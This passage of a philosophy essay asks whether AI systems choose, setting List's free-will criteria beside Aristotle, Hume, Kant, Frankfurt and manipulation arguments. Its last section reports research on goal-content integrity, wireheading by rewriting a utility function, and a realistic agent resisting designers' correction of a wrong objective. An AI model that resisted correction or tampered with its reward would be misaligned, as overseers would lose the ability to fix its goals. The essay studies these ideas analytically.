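A person set the penalty, but that doesn't matter for this condition. List rejects the idea that free will requires control over everything that shaped one's preferences, since no human has such control. Samuel's argument that a machine's intentions are its programmer's therefore does not count against List's account without a further reason why the origin of a goal matters.

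### What "explanatorily indispensable" demands

Nearly anything can meet the three conditions if we describe it generously enough. In a draft from late 2024, List (2024) therefore also required that viewing the system as a choosing agent be "explanatorily indispensable". This means that explanations that don't mention choice must fail, not just that talk of goals is convenient.

The thermostat clearly doesn't meet this demand, because its mechanism explains everything it does. List thinks the same about a chess computer. We can say that it follows a fixed function from each position to the next, without saying that it picks the best move. He admits in a footnote that this description may not eliminate choice, because stating the function may require mentioning the computer's objective.

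By March 2025, List had lowered the requirement, so that the agent view only has to be "explanatorily superior" to the alternatives. This matters for language models because engineers can in principle give a mechanical explanation of why an agent bought a particular cinema ticket, by tracing every multiplication that led to the purchase. But that explanation would be practically useless to someone who wanted to know why the agent had picked the late showing, whereas "it was looking for the cheapest seat" might answer the question.

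### A Minecraft player and an imaginary drone

List set out criteria for free will but did not try to show that any current system meets them. Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, argued that some do in *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will* (2025). His first case is Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023 by connecting a language model to the computer game Minecraft. Voyager proposes its next task, writes code to carry it out, corrects the code when it fails, and saves code that works for reuse. If it starts in a desert, it may learn to collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron.

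His second case, "Spitenik", is an imaginary assassin drone. Martela argues in the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, that the "best (and only viable)" way to explain both systems is to assume that they have goals, face alternatives and act on intentions. He calls this functional free will and says it doesn't entail consciousness. He also separates it from physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. List objects to this contrast because it makes functional free will sound like a lesser kind, when in his view free will exists only at the level of agents.

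Voyager is the more useful case, because it exists and other researchers can examine it. To explain why it collected cactus, we would naturally mention the task it had set itself and what it had found nearby. But Wang and colleagues published its instructions, which include the overall aim of discovering as many diverse things as possible. Some of its behaviour can therefore be explained by its instructions and program design, so "only viable" is too strong, though "best" may still be right. Voyager is good evidence against the idea that such systems merely follow a given path, but it does not count against premise 1, that humans set the goal, because the tasks it sets itself are sub-goals of an aim that people wrote.

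The drone example adds less because the drone's behaviour is stipulated. It can show what List's conditions imply, but not that any actual drone meets them.

### Four systems compared

In the first three columns of the table, we apply List's conditions generously. The last column gives the verdict after we also consider whether the agent view explains more than rival views do.

| System | Intentional agency | Alternative possibilities | Causal control | Verdict |
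|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely: one reading and one target | On or off, with no comparison of results | Changing the target changes what it does | No for List and Drescher, a borderline case for Dennett |
| Satnav | Map as belief, destination and costs as desires | Several routes, including ones it rejects | Changing the costs can change the route | Yes on McCarthy's and Drescher's tests, probably no on List's |
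| Chess program | Position as belief, winning as desire | All legal moves | Changing how it scores positions can change the move | Yes for Dennett, no for List |
| Language-model agent | Disputed: it may lack stable beliefs and goals | Yes, if it is an agent at all | Disputed: its stated goal may not drive its actions | Yes for Martela, open for List |

There is little disagreement about the thermostat. For the satnav and the chess program, the dispute is mainly about List's extra demand. List doesn't give a verdict on satnavs, but he names both route planners and chess computers as examples of narrow AI, and his argument about chess applies to both. A short description of Dijkstra's algorithm explains everything the five-road program does, so viewing it as an agent adds little.

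List's verdict on chess is harder to defend. There are more than 10^40 legal chess positions, so nobody could write out the function from each position to the next, and an opponent who had to rely on such a function would lose. An opponent who assumes that the program is trying to win can at least make sense of its moves. If a mechanical explanation fails when it is infeasible in practice, as List suggests for complex AI systems, a strong chess program is closer to the language model than to the thermostat. He could answer that the program's code is still short and intelligible, whereas the numbers inside a language model are not. But the code is intelligible partly because it describes a search for the best move.

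With the language-model agent, the disagreement comes earlier, at the first and third conditions. List's own test suggests checking what the agent does when a request is reworded without changing its meaning. An agent that acts on a stable goal should still do the same thing. If it buys a different ticket because the user wrote "film" instead of "movie", something other than its apparent goal changed what it did.

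### Does this let in too much?

Critics may feel that a theory must be mistaken if it implies that satnavs choose. List responds by setting a threshold for agency, while Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree. They name seven capacities: representing the environment and possible behaviours, having goals, expecting different behaviours to lead to results of different value, deciding between behaviours on that basis, planning and monitoring one's own actions, learning from mistaken expectations, and doing all this more or less independently. A system can have each capacity to a different degree.

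Motion-sensitive light switches have hardly any agency on this scale. Sponge larvae swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle on a reef, and a robot vacuum cleaner can learn the layout of a room and switch itself on when there is dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we remember how limited its agency is. The five-road program represents roads, has a goal, calculates totals and selects a route, but it doesn't learn. A satnav that detects a missed turn and plans a new route also monitors its progress.

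Their scale makes it easier to say how people differ from current AI agents. People also remember episodes from their lives, reflect on themselves, have feelings, and regulate their behaviour by social norms. They can also change their final goals, whereas AI agents still mostly get theirs from outside. Chai and Railton think that chatbots lack a unified self and feelings, and that their "supportiveness" is only a shallow simulation.

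But like Wiener, they reject the old saying that a machine can only give back what people put into it. The developers of AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that also learned by playing against itself, argued that it got better as they removed human input. AlphaZero still got its rules and the goal of winning from people, but it shows that people can set the goal and leave more of the choosing to the machine with good results.

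The philosopher Sven Nyholm objects that such systems don't act on their own. In a passage List quotes, he says we should think of human-robot collaborations in which people start, supervise and manage what the robot does. A self-driving car does nothing until someone gives it a destination. List answers that a system may choose while it is active even if it needs a human to activate it, much as a hibernating animal is still an agent when it wakes. He also imagines a drone that guards a coastline for a long time and responds to threats nobody had defined in advance. Nyholm's objection doesn't show that the system makes no selections between the start and the finish, though it would still matter for responsibility, because the people who start and supervise a system share in what it does.

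### Is a useful description a true one?

Dennett's account needs a way to distinguish real agents from things that are only figuratively described as agents. It can be useful to say that a river "wants" to reach the sea, but nobody concludes that rivers have desires. Someone who denies that AI makes choices could say that a satnav "prefers" the motorway only in the same figurative sense.

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg proposed using probability theory to calculate whether a system's behaviour is better described as that of a device or an agent. They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. In a simplified version of their method, an observer watches a car pass ten junctions, each with two exits, and the car always takes the exit on the best route to the station. If the observer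 has no idea which exit a device would take, the probability of these ten turns is 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024. If the car is an agent heading for one of eight equally likely places, and only the best route to the station includes these turns, the probability is 1 in 8. An observer who began with no preference for either description should now favour the agent by 128 to 1. After only three junctions, the odds would have been even.

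The calculation shows that describing a system in terms of goals can be justified when it predicts more with fewer assumptions. But the result depends on what the observer knows. Someone who had read the car's program would have predicted all ten turns without mentioning an agent. The calculation also can't distinguish the car that searches from the one with the stored table, because they take the same turns. *Interrogating artificial agency* accordingly argues that we have to consider a system's architecture as well as its behaviour when we judge whether it is an agent. On Drescher's account, the architecture determines the answer.

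In reply to the worry about observers, List prefers to treat a good explanation as evidence of agency, where Dennett makes it the definition. He compares it to a driving licence, which is a sign that someone can drive but isn't what the ability consists in. If researchers one day learned to explain everything a language model does by its internal calculations, treating it as an agent might no longer be the better explanation, but it would be strange if the model thereby lost the ability to choose. On List's version, we would have lost only a piece of evidence. He then has to say what the ability itself consists in, however. For McCarthy and Drescher, it consists in comparing alternatives and acting on the result.

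Keshet's *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) denies that language models choose even the route to a goal. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Keshet argues that this randomness makes the text more varied but doesn't make the model its author. List would agree, since he doesn't think choice requires unpredictability or random algorithms.

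Some models generate several candidate answers and keep the most frequent or most consistent one. Keshet considers this statistical selection rather than deliberation, because the model doesn't recognise the candidates as competing reasons or commit itself to the winner. He compares a model to a thermometer, whose reading is about the temperature only for the people who read it. On this view, a system can deliberate only if its states mean something to the system itself. Keshet's main conclusion is that language models can't be morally responsible, and commitment may well be a reasonable requirement for moral responsibility. It is too strong a requirement for thin choice, which only requires a system to keep one candidate because it scores better than the others.

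Keshet also describes training as learning to predict human text, with the model generating its own text only afterwards. That fits the first stage of training but leaves out reinforcement learning, in which many current models produce their own answers and receive rewards for good ones. Reinforcement learning weakens the argument that training consists only of imitating patterns in text, though it doesn't show that the answers mean anything to the model.

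### Functional autonomy and free will

Two philosophers of science at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran criticise List more directly in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that he confuses functional autonomy with the kind of free will that makes someone responsible. They instead propose three levels. Systems at the first level can pursue fixed ends flexibly without human help, much like a self-driving car. Those at the second can also revise their ultimate goals on the basis of values. The third level adds sensitivity to norms and reasons, and with it moral responsibility. They put all current AI systems at the first level.

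In one of their arguments, List's critics follow the philosopher Robert Kane in holding that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends. A system whose goal was coded by a developer can never meet this requirement, they argue, however cleverly it pursues that goal. This is a newer form of Samuel's argument. The critics complain that List avoids the requirement by calling it impossibly strict. But if they want to apply it to machines, they need to explain how people meet it.

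List's third condition requires that beliefs and goals be causes that make a difference to the action, so the critics are also wrong to say that he treats them as convenient summaries without causal power. He argues that physical details are often the wrong place to look for what controls an action.

The critics also fear what they call algorithmic responsibility evasion, in which a developer says that "the system decided, not us". Their fear has some basis. Martela is more careful than such a developer in the university's press text, but the text still says that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent. List doesn't draw this conclusion, because he holds that responsibility requires both free will and a capacity for moral thought. And the developer's excuse would be poor even if the system had chosen, just as a company that sends out an untrained driver can't escape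 blame by pointing out that the driver chose the route.

The critics define functional autonomy as a system's ability to "choose and adapt" without human intervention at the time. They therefore accept that systems at the first level choose in the thin sense, and deny only that this amounts to free will. Their second level is close to thick choice, but they add that revising goals on the basis of values requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride, since nothing can matter to a system that feels nothing. They support this partly with surveys of when people ascribe free will to robots. Such surveys can show what people associate with free will, but not whether a system without feelings could examine its goals and reject one.

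## Whether human choosers set their own ends

If choosing requires setting one's own goals (premise 3), then people who choose must set theirs. Aristotle and Hume, in two of the most influential accounts of human action, suggest that people don't, at least where "goal" means a final end.

### Aristotle on means and ends

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power". He holds that we choose what we settle on after deliberating, and that "we deliberate not about ends but about means". A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, or a statesman about whether to produce law and order. They assume the end and consider how to reach it, and if several ways would work, they look for the easiest and best one. We wish to be healthy and choose the acts that will make us healthy. We also wish to be happy, but he thinks we can't well say that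 we choose to be.

Aristotle compares deliberation to analysing a construction in geometry. The doctor works back from health to something she can do now, so the last step she discovers is the first one she takes. A program could search the five-road map the same way, ignoring the school penalty. From A, the goal is 5 minutes away. From B, it is 8 minutes away directly, or 1 + 5 = 6 through A. From S, it is 4 + 5 = 9 through A, or 2 + 6 = 8 through B. The search ends by selecting the road from S to B, which is the first road the car will take.

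Aristotle still wouldn't have said that the program chooses. He thought that children and animals act voluntarily without choosing, because choice needs reason, and that it also needs desire and a settled character. He denied that people deliberate where an exact method leaves no doubt, as in spelling, and calculating the shortest route over five known roads looks similar. He thought people do deliberate about navigating a ship, an art that nobody had fully worked out, so a satnav that must guess at traffic comes a little closer to deliberating. But he never required a chooser to set the end, so his account counts against premise 3, though it doesn't show that machines choose.

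Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle meant it literally when he denied that we deliberate about ends. Many modern readers think he meant only that a doctor takes healing for granted during a particular deliberation, having decided earlier to become a doctor. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation About Ends*, takes the denial literally. She points out that he repeats the claim in several works and insists that deliberation must stop somewhere. When he describes his own inquiries into happiness, he uses verbs such as "consider" and "examine", but not the verb for deliberating.

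She reads Aristotle as saying that we deliberate about and choose only what is in our power, and that our ends come from nature, which for human beings includes language and politics. We can reason about our ends in other ways, but we don't choose them. If she is right, Aristotle's view is almost the reverse of premise 3, because a person can choose only if they already have an end.

### Hume on reason and passion

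In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that reason discovers mathematical truths and relations of cause and effect, but that these discoveries alone don't move anybody to act. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Hume also argues that reason can't resist a passion, because only an impulse can oppose another impulse. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

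Hume thinks a passion can be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a false belief, as when I long for a fruit that I wrongly think delicious, or it may lead me to choose means that won't achieve the end. Correcting the mistake ends the longing, or the wish to use those means. Without such a mistake, reason can't condemn the passion, even in someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched.

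A driver who slows down near a school may feel that she has reasoned her way to an end. Hume would attribute this feeling to what he calls calm passions, which we mistake for reason because they disturb us so little. One of these is kindness to children, which he describes as an instinct "originally implanted in our natures". On his account, the driver did not choose this end, just as a satnav does not choose its destination. Yet he still speaks of people choosing means, and even of choosing their own ruin.

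If either philosopher is right, premise 3 implies that people don't choose. A doctor who picks one drug over another wouldn't be choosing, because she never chose to value health. Few people would accept that. A defender of the argument must therefore show that people do set their final ends, or replace premise 3 with a weaker premise.

### Working out what an end consists in

Several philosophers reply that we do deliberate about ends, by working out what a vague end consists in. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, distinguishes two meanings of Aristotle's phrase "toward the end". It can refer to instruments, such as a cloak that keeps someone warm or a drug that relieves pain, or to constituents, which partly or wholly realise the end just by existing. Someone who wants a good life and wonders whether it should include close friendships is trying to work out what a good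 life would be, rather than looking for a tool that will produce one.

Wiggins cites as evidence Aristotle's remark that choices reveal character better than actions do. He thinks choices can reveal character only if they show what a person takes the end to be. For example, a self-indulgent man's choices show that he has misconceived the end.

In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) uses "specification" to mean making an end more precise, which he distinguishes from both applying a rule by deduction and finding means to an end. He argues that the ends and norms we start from need not cover every possible act. A driver who wants to get home quickly might therefore specify her end as getting home quickly without endangering anyone.

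Richardson expects followers of Hume to object that changing an end in this way may still not be rational. The dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends* addresses the related worry that people might specify their ends arbitrarily. It notes that our other ends, which may conflict, affect how best to specify any one of them, and it uses Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom to explain how to specify ends well.

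Aurel Kolnai argued in an article of the early 1960s that we deliberate about ends, and Cammack cites him for the view that ends are all we choose. For example, a driver who hesitates between the school street and the other road home already knows how to get there, but she hasn't settled how much she cares about speed compared with safety.

If specifying a vague end counts as setting one's ends, people set theirs and premise 3 stands. But premise 2, that the system finds only the means, then becomes doubtful. An AI agent asked to arrange "a fun evening" has to settle what counts as fun before it can look for tickets. If specifying doesn't count, because somebody or something else supplied the general end, then people may not set their own ends either, since none of us chose to want happiness.

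A defender could reply that a person judges which version of the goal is worth having, while an agent only predicts which version its user would accept. That may be true of many agents, and the difference resembles Taylor's distinction between strong and weak evaluation. But this reply replaces the test in premise 3, which was about who set the goal, with a test of how the chooser reasons about it.

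### Kant and the law one gives oneself

Immanuel Kant gave a strong reason to think that rational agents can't simply receive their ends. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he contrasts autonomy with heteronomy. An autonomous will acts on principles that it could also will as laws for everyone, while a heteronomous will takes its law from something outside itself, such as an object it wants. In one of his examples, a shopkeeper charges everyone the same fair price because honesty is good for business. If that is his only reason, the rule binds him only as long as he wants profit.

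*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) treats this self-government as a very advanced form of autonomy that requires some kind of consciousness, and distinguishes it from two other forms. A self-driven system keeps going without human feedback, like a robotic laboratory that designs experiments to test its hypotheses and uses the results to form new ones. An authentic system's actions also reflect what it has experienced and learned as an individual. The five-road program is self-driven at most.

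Kant's distinction doesn't make premise 3 true, however, because the shopkeeper still chooses his prices. Heteronomy is a fault in someone's basis for choosing, and Kant even used the term "animal choice" for choice that only inclination can determine. He held that the same moral law binds every rational being, so on his view people don't select it from alternatives. He also thought that everyone wants happiness by natural necessity, which is close to Aristotle's view.

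Another of Kant's remarks is more useful to a defender. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he wrote that other people can force me to do things that serve as means to an end, but can't force me to *have* an end, because only I can make something my end. On this view, a driver who enters a destination only makes the satnav behave as though it had an end. That would also undermine premise 1, that the system pursues a goal that humans set.

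### Is a route-finder a wanton?

Harry Frankfurt tried to explain what is special about human choosers without requiring them to create their ends. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he defines a second-order volition as wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A "wanton" has desires but no such volitions, so he doesn't care which desire moves him. Frankfurt thought all nonhuman animals with desires and all very young children are wantons.

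He illustrates the idea with two drug addicts. Both crave the drug and both want to stop taking it. The unwilling addict sides with his desire to stop, so when he gives in, he feels defeated by the craving. The wanton addict has the same conflict but doesn't care which desire he acts on.

The five-road program resembles the wanton addict. It adds the school penalty to the minutes and picks the route with the lowest total, and it has no preference about whether the penalty should be 3 minutes or half a minute. But a wanton has desires, so the comparison works only if the program's minutes and penalty count as desires. They would on List's account, but somebody who rejects that account should say that the program isn't even a wanton.

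A wanton lacks free will in Frankfurt's special sense, which requires caring which desires move you. But Frankfurt allows that a wanton may reason extremely well and deliberate about how to get what he wants, and that an animal can be free to run wherever it likes. His account therefore helps to separate thick choice from thin choice, but it gives no reason to deny that a wanton chooses a route.

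An engineer might try to supply what is missing by adding a second program that reviews the school penalty every month and lowers it from 3 minutes to 1 if accident records show that the street is safe. The combined system would then have something like a preference about which penalties should affect the car's route. But the engineer wrote the standard for the review, so a critic can ask the same question about that standard.

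### Strawson's regress

The philosopher Galen Strawson argued in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) that the same problem arises for people. His argument can be put in four steps.

1. What you do for reasons depends on your character, desires and values.
2. To be ultimately responsible for what you do, you must therefore be ultimately responsible for those things, which means that you must have chosen them.
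3. To choose them for reasons, you must already have had some standard by which to choose.
4. To be responsible for that standard, you must have chosen it by an earlier standard, and so on.

People choose their ends by some standard, and to choose that standard they would need an earlier one. Nobody can complete an endless series of such choices, so every series must start from a standard that the person didn't choose. People who later improve themselves still rely on a standard they already have. For example, a driver who decides to become more patient does so because she already values patience.

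Aristotle considers a similar objection in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, that we all pursue what appears good to us and our character determines what appears good. He replies that we are partly responsible for our characters because we form them through repeated action, as athletes do by training. An unjust man may be unable to stop being unjust, just as someone who has dropped a stone down a hole can't get it back, but at the start he could have avoided becoming unjust.

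Strawson could ask what led the man to begin acting unjustly, before he had formed that character. Aristotle's second reply avoids this question. He says that even if nature fixes people's final goal, what they do to attain it is still up to them, so virtue and vice remain voluntary. He therefore thought people could be good or bad without having chosen their final goal, which contradicts premise 5 if that premise applies to people.

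Strawson's conclusion is about ultimate responsibility, and he doesn't deny that people choose. In one of his examples, you are about to spend your last ten pounds on a cake when you see somebody collecting for charity outside the shop. You can still consider both options and decide. But if premise 3 required a chooser to have set all of her standards, the regress would imply that no one has ever chosen anything.

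### People with designers

Other philosophers imagine people whose characters somebody else has arranged. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, describe such manipulation arguments as common in the literature. Derk Pereboom set out a well-known one in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), in which a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. Pereboom tells the story in four versions:

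- neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning directly;
- neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly;
- his family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist;
- he became selfish through ordinary causes in a deterministic world.

In every version, Plum approves of the desire he acts on and could have responded to different reasons. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first version. He then argues that no difference between one version and the next is large enough to make Plum responsible, so Plum isn't responsible in the last version either.

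In an example from Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006), a goddess called Diana intervenes only once in a deterministic universe. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a fertilised egg, or zygote, atom by atom, knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie, who will deliberate rationally and bring the event about. If Ernie isn't responsible because of how he began, and his zygote doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary one in the same universe, then nobody there is responsible.

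Frankfurt held instead that a person who acts from a character that manipulators gave him can still be responsible, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. Even if the arguments show that Plum and Ernie aren't responsible for what they do, both men still deliberate and choose.

### Hakli and Mäkelä on engineered goals

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, apply this kind of reasoning to machines. Philosophers often argue that robots can't be responsible because they lack some necessary capacity, but engineers can reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that a robot could be conscious, have emotions and reflect critically on its values. They argue that it might still not be responsible, because of how it acquired these capacities.

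They rely on a theory that Mele set out in an earlier book, *Autonomous Agents* (1995). In his example, Ann is a philosopher who loves working twelve hours a day. Her equally talented colleague Beth has decided after years of reflection that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to work like Ann, so he hires brainwashers to replace her values with Ann's. Beth now enjoys her long days and approves of her new values when she reflects on them. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although they are now psychologically alike in every relevant way.

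For Mele, a value isn't authentically a person's own if she can't get rid of it and didn't bring about that inability herself. He applies the same test to an agent that a devil creates with such values already in place. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots are in a similar position. Even a robot that learns needs an objective, such as a reward to maximise, or it would have no motive to learn. Its programmers supply that objective, and the robot seems unable to get rid of it.

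Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate the reply that genes and upbringing program people too. They answer that the kind of influence is what matters, and that engineering resembles manipulation more than it resembles the way people ordinarily acquire values. They imagine a soldier's son who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of bloodshed, he begins to doubt his aims, gives up almost everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we could even imagine a robot doing this.

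Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, replies that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories make such agents much harder to design. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument doesn't support premise 3 anyway, since they accept that robots can make decisions and plan their actions. Their argument is still relevant here because it is a serious attempt to explain why installed goals might be worse than inherited ones.

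### Programmers, evolution and parents

Unlike evolution, programmers have a purpose. A designer's purpose may give us somebody else to blame, but it doesn't by itself change how the designed agent chooses. Diana has a purpose too, and Ernie deliberates exactly as he would if the same zygote had formed by chance. Parents also often mean to shape their children's goals.

Hakli and Mäkelä don't rely on this difference, because on Mele's account the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. This creates a problem for them, because some human values would then also count as compelled. Evolution gave people an aversion to pain and a fondness for their children, and most people can't simply get rid of either. Actions that spring from these values would face the same objection as a robot's.

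The history of a goal could still matter in another way. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to judge for herself and destroyed values she had chosen with care. Nobody does that to a newborn child, who has no such ability, or to a robot that had no values before its programmers gave it some. This explains why Beth has been wronged, but it doesn't distinguish robots from children. The soldier's son differs from the robots that Hakli and Mäkelä describe in that he can later give up what his father taught him.

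Reflective endorsement, in which an agent examines its goals and approves of them, doesn't separate the cases either. It distinguishes people from the five-road program, which doesn't examine its goal. But Beth endorses her new values because the brainwashers also changed the standards she judges them by. Engineers could train a robot to approve of its objective in much the same way, and a strict upbringing can have a similar effect on a child.

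The ability to revise goals piece by piece is more promising. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared human knowledge to a ship that sailors must rebuild at sea, replacing one plank while they stand on the others. People can revise their ends in a similar way, using some of their values to criticise others. Strawson could point out that a person's original values influence every revision, which is a good objection to ultimate responsibility. But no single value has to be permanent, and a person who can replace many of them differs in an important way from a program that can't replace any of its goals.

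This ability also comes in degrees. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler describes three features that Margaret Boden, a philosopher of artificial intelligence, thought made a system more autonomous. The mechanisms that direct its behaviour reflect its past experience, emerge from its own workings without a designer dictating them in detail, and are open to its own reflection and revision. Wheeler adds that a fully autonomous agent must arrive at its own life plan and be able to change it in response to experience and evidence. None of Boden's three features excludes machines, though Wheeler leaves open whether planning a life requires consciousness.

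If the ability to revise goals is what matters, Hakli and Mäkelä's argument has a gap. A robot may always need some objective, but it doesn't follow that it must keep the same one. Some robots may be unable to change their first objective because engineers protected that part of the code, but being designed doesn't by itself prevent a robot from changing it. Whether a system built to maximise an objective would ever have a reason to change it is a separate, formal question.

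A defender could therefore replace premise 3 with the claim that choosing requires the ability to revise one's goals. Most adults pass this test to some degree, and the five-road program fails it. But the test is still too strict to cover all choices. A four-year-old who picks strawberry ice cream over vanilla probably can't examine or give up her liking for sweet things. Aristotle would have called her act voluntary but not chosen, whereas most people today would say she chose strawberry.

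## Whether an optimiser can change its own objective

Suppose engineers let a machine rewrite all of its own code, including the code for its objective. Some AI researchers think the machine would improve almost everything else about itself and leave the objective alone. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that nearly all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions, which are objectives that give every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

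In a talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books. A malicious arsonist suggests that it adopt the goal of burning them. If the agent agreed, it would spend its future destroying what it now wants to keep. It decides while it still loves books, so it has good reason to refuse.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its present final goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has it later. He calls this tendency goal-content integrity. He limits the argument to final goals, because agents routinely change their sub-goals when they learn something new. For example, a satnav drops the sub-goal of reaching the motorway when it receives a report that the motorway is closed.

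### A delivery system considers a new objective

A hypothetical program runs a fleet of delivery vans, and its objective counts only parcels. It can replace this objective with "parcels minus 5 per accident". If it keeps the old objective, it will make the vans hurry, and it predicts 100 parcels and 4 accidents. If it switches, it will slow them down, and it predicts 90 parcels and no accidents.

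| Option | Parcels | Accidents | Score by the old objective | Score by the new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old objective | 100 | 4 | 100 | 100 − 20 = 80 |
| Switch to the new one | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The program uses its current objective to decide whether to switch, so it keeps the one it has. Most people would prefer the new objective, but that doesn't affect the calculation. If somebody else installed the new objective, the program would keep that one, because switching back would lower its score under the new objective from 90 to 80.

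This shows that the program won't change its objective, which is weaker than showing that it can't. It is a case of McCarthy's "I can, but I won't". The program represents the switch as an option, predicts the result and rejects it, so it has made a choice, in the thin sense, about its own objective. The five-road program can't make that choice because it can't act on its school penalty.

Sometimes a program can score higher on its old objective by switching to a new one. Suppose the town council offers a contract worth 15 parcels to any firm whose program counts accidents. Switching would then score 90 + 15 = 105 by the old objective, against 100 for keeping it, so the program switches. Any bonus above 10 parcels would be enough. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) has a similar example, in which a system that has become very poor accepts payment to adopt the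 goal of promoting a marketer's products.

The program might instead keep its old objective and promise to drive carefully. But once it had the contract, hurrying would again deliver more parcels, and the council could foresee this. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) that an agent can make such promises credible by changing what it wants. This works only if other agents' behaviour matters to it and they can at least partly observe its utility function. If the council can't check the program's code, it has no reason to reward the change.

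Bostrom lists other exceptions. An agent might delete part of a utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter, or it might already have the goal of becoming a compassionate agent. In each case, the agent's present goal gives it a reason to make the change. Miller and colleagues state the general rule that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects better results from the change, as judged by its current function.

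The changes could still add up. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. It gives weight to its programmers' wishes so that they won't switch it off, then to humanity's flourishing so that others won't fear it. After ages of competition with equally powerful machines, paper clips are only a small part of its goals. Its goals are then very different from the one people gave it, although it made each change to serve the goals it had at the time. A machine with no rivals would probably keep its original goal.

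### Three ways to value the future

The argument assumes that an agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present objective. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined what happens without these assumptions. In their model, each action determines both what the agent does in the world and which utility function it will use from the next step on. A second version lets the agent replace its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. The agent adds up its expected utility over all future steps, giving less weight to later ones.

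"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" defines three types of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present function but assumes that rewriting itself won't change how it acts. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but expects its future self to act on the rewritten function.

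The delivery program illustrates the difference. Suppose it had a third option, an objective that awards 1,000 points whatever happens, and that the vans would stay in the depot if the program adopted it. Each type of agent would value the options as follows.

| Type of agent | Keep "parcels" | Switch to "parcels minus 5 per accident" | Switch to "1,000 whatever happens" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 90 | 1,000 |
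| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Realistic | 100 | 90 | 0 |

The hedonistic program picks the third option and delivers nothing. The ignorant program does not distinguish between the options, so it may switch by accident. Only the realistic program reliably keeps delivering parcels.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. In their model, utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A hedonistic agent can guarantee this total by adopting a utility function that always returns 1, so adopting one is always optimal for it. In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command to set its utility to 1 for ever, whether or not it wins.

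For realistic agents, the proof goes step by step. If the agent considers a new policy that would act worse, by its original utility function, in some situation it might meet, it foresees the loss. It therefore values the new policy less than one that acts well, and won't adopt it. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster.

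The proof assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite will do. A realistic agent could still cheat in other ways, such as tampering with the chessboard program so that it reports wins. The result also implies that if designers get the first utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

Whether an optimiser preserves its objective therefore depends on how its designers define value. A defender of goal preservation could reply that even the hedonistic agent keeps one thing fixed, its rule of maximising its future scores. Miller and colleagues say something similar about an agent that tampers with its own internal score. In their view, it hasn't abandoned its goal, and people were wrong about what the goal was. This reply is plausible, but if we call whatever rule the agent never changes its "final goal", it is true by definition that the agent never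 changes its final goal, and we learn nothing about what the agent will do.

### Totschnig on meaning and validity

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, rejects the goal-preservation argument as applied to machines with a general understanding of the world. He points out that engineers who call a machine autonomous usually mean only operational autonomy, whereas philosophers who follow Kant mean something closer to goal autonomy. He calls the latter full autonomy and argues that a machine could have it in principle, but he does not claim that anyone can build such a machine now.

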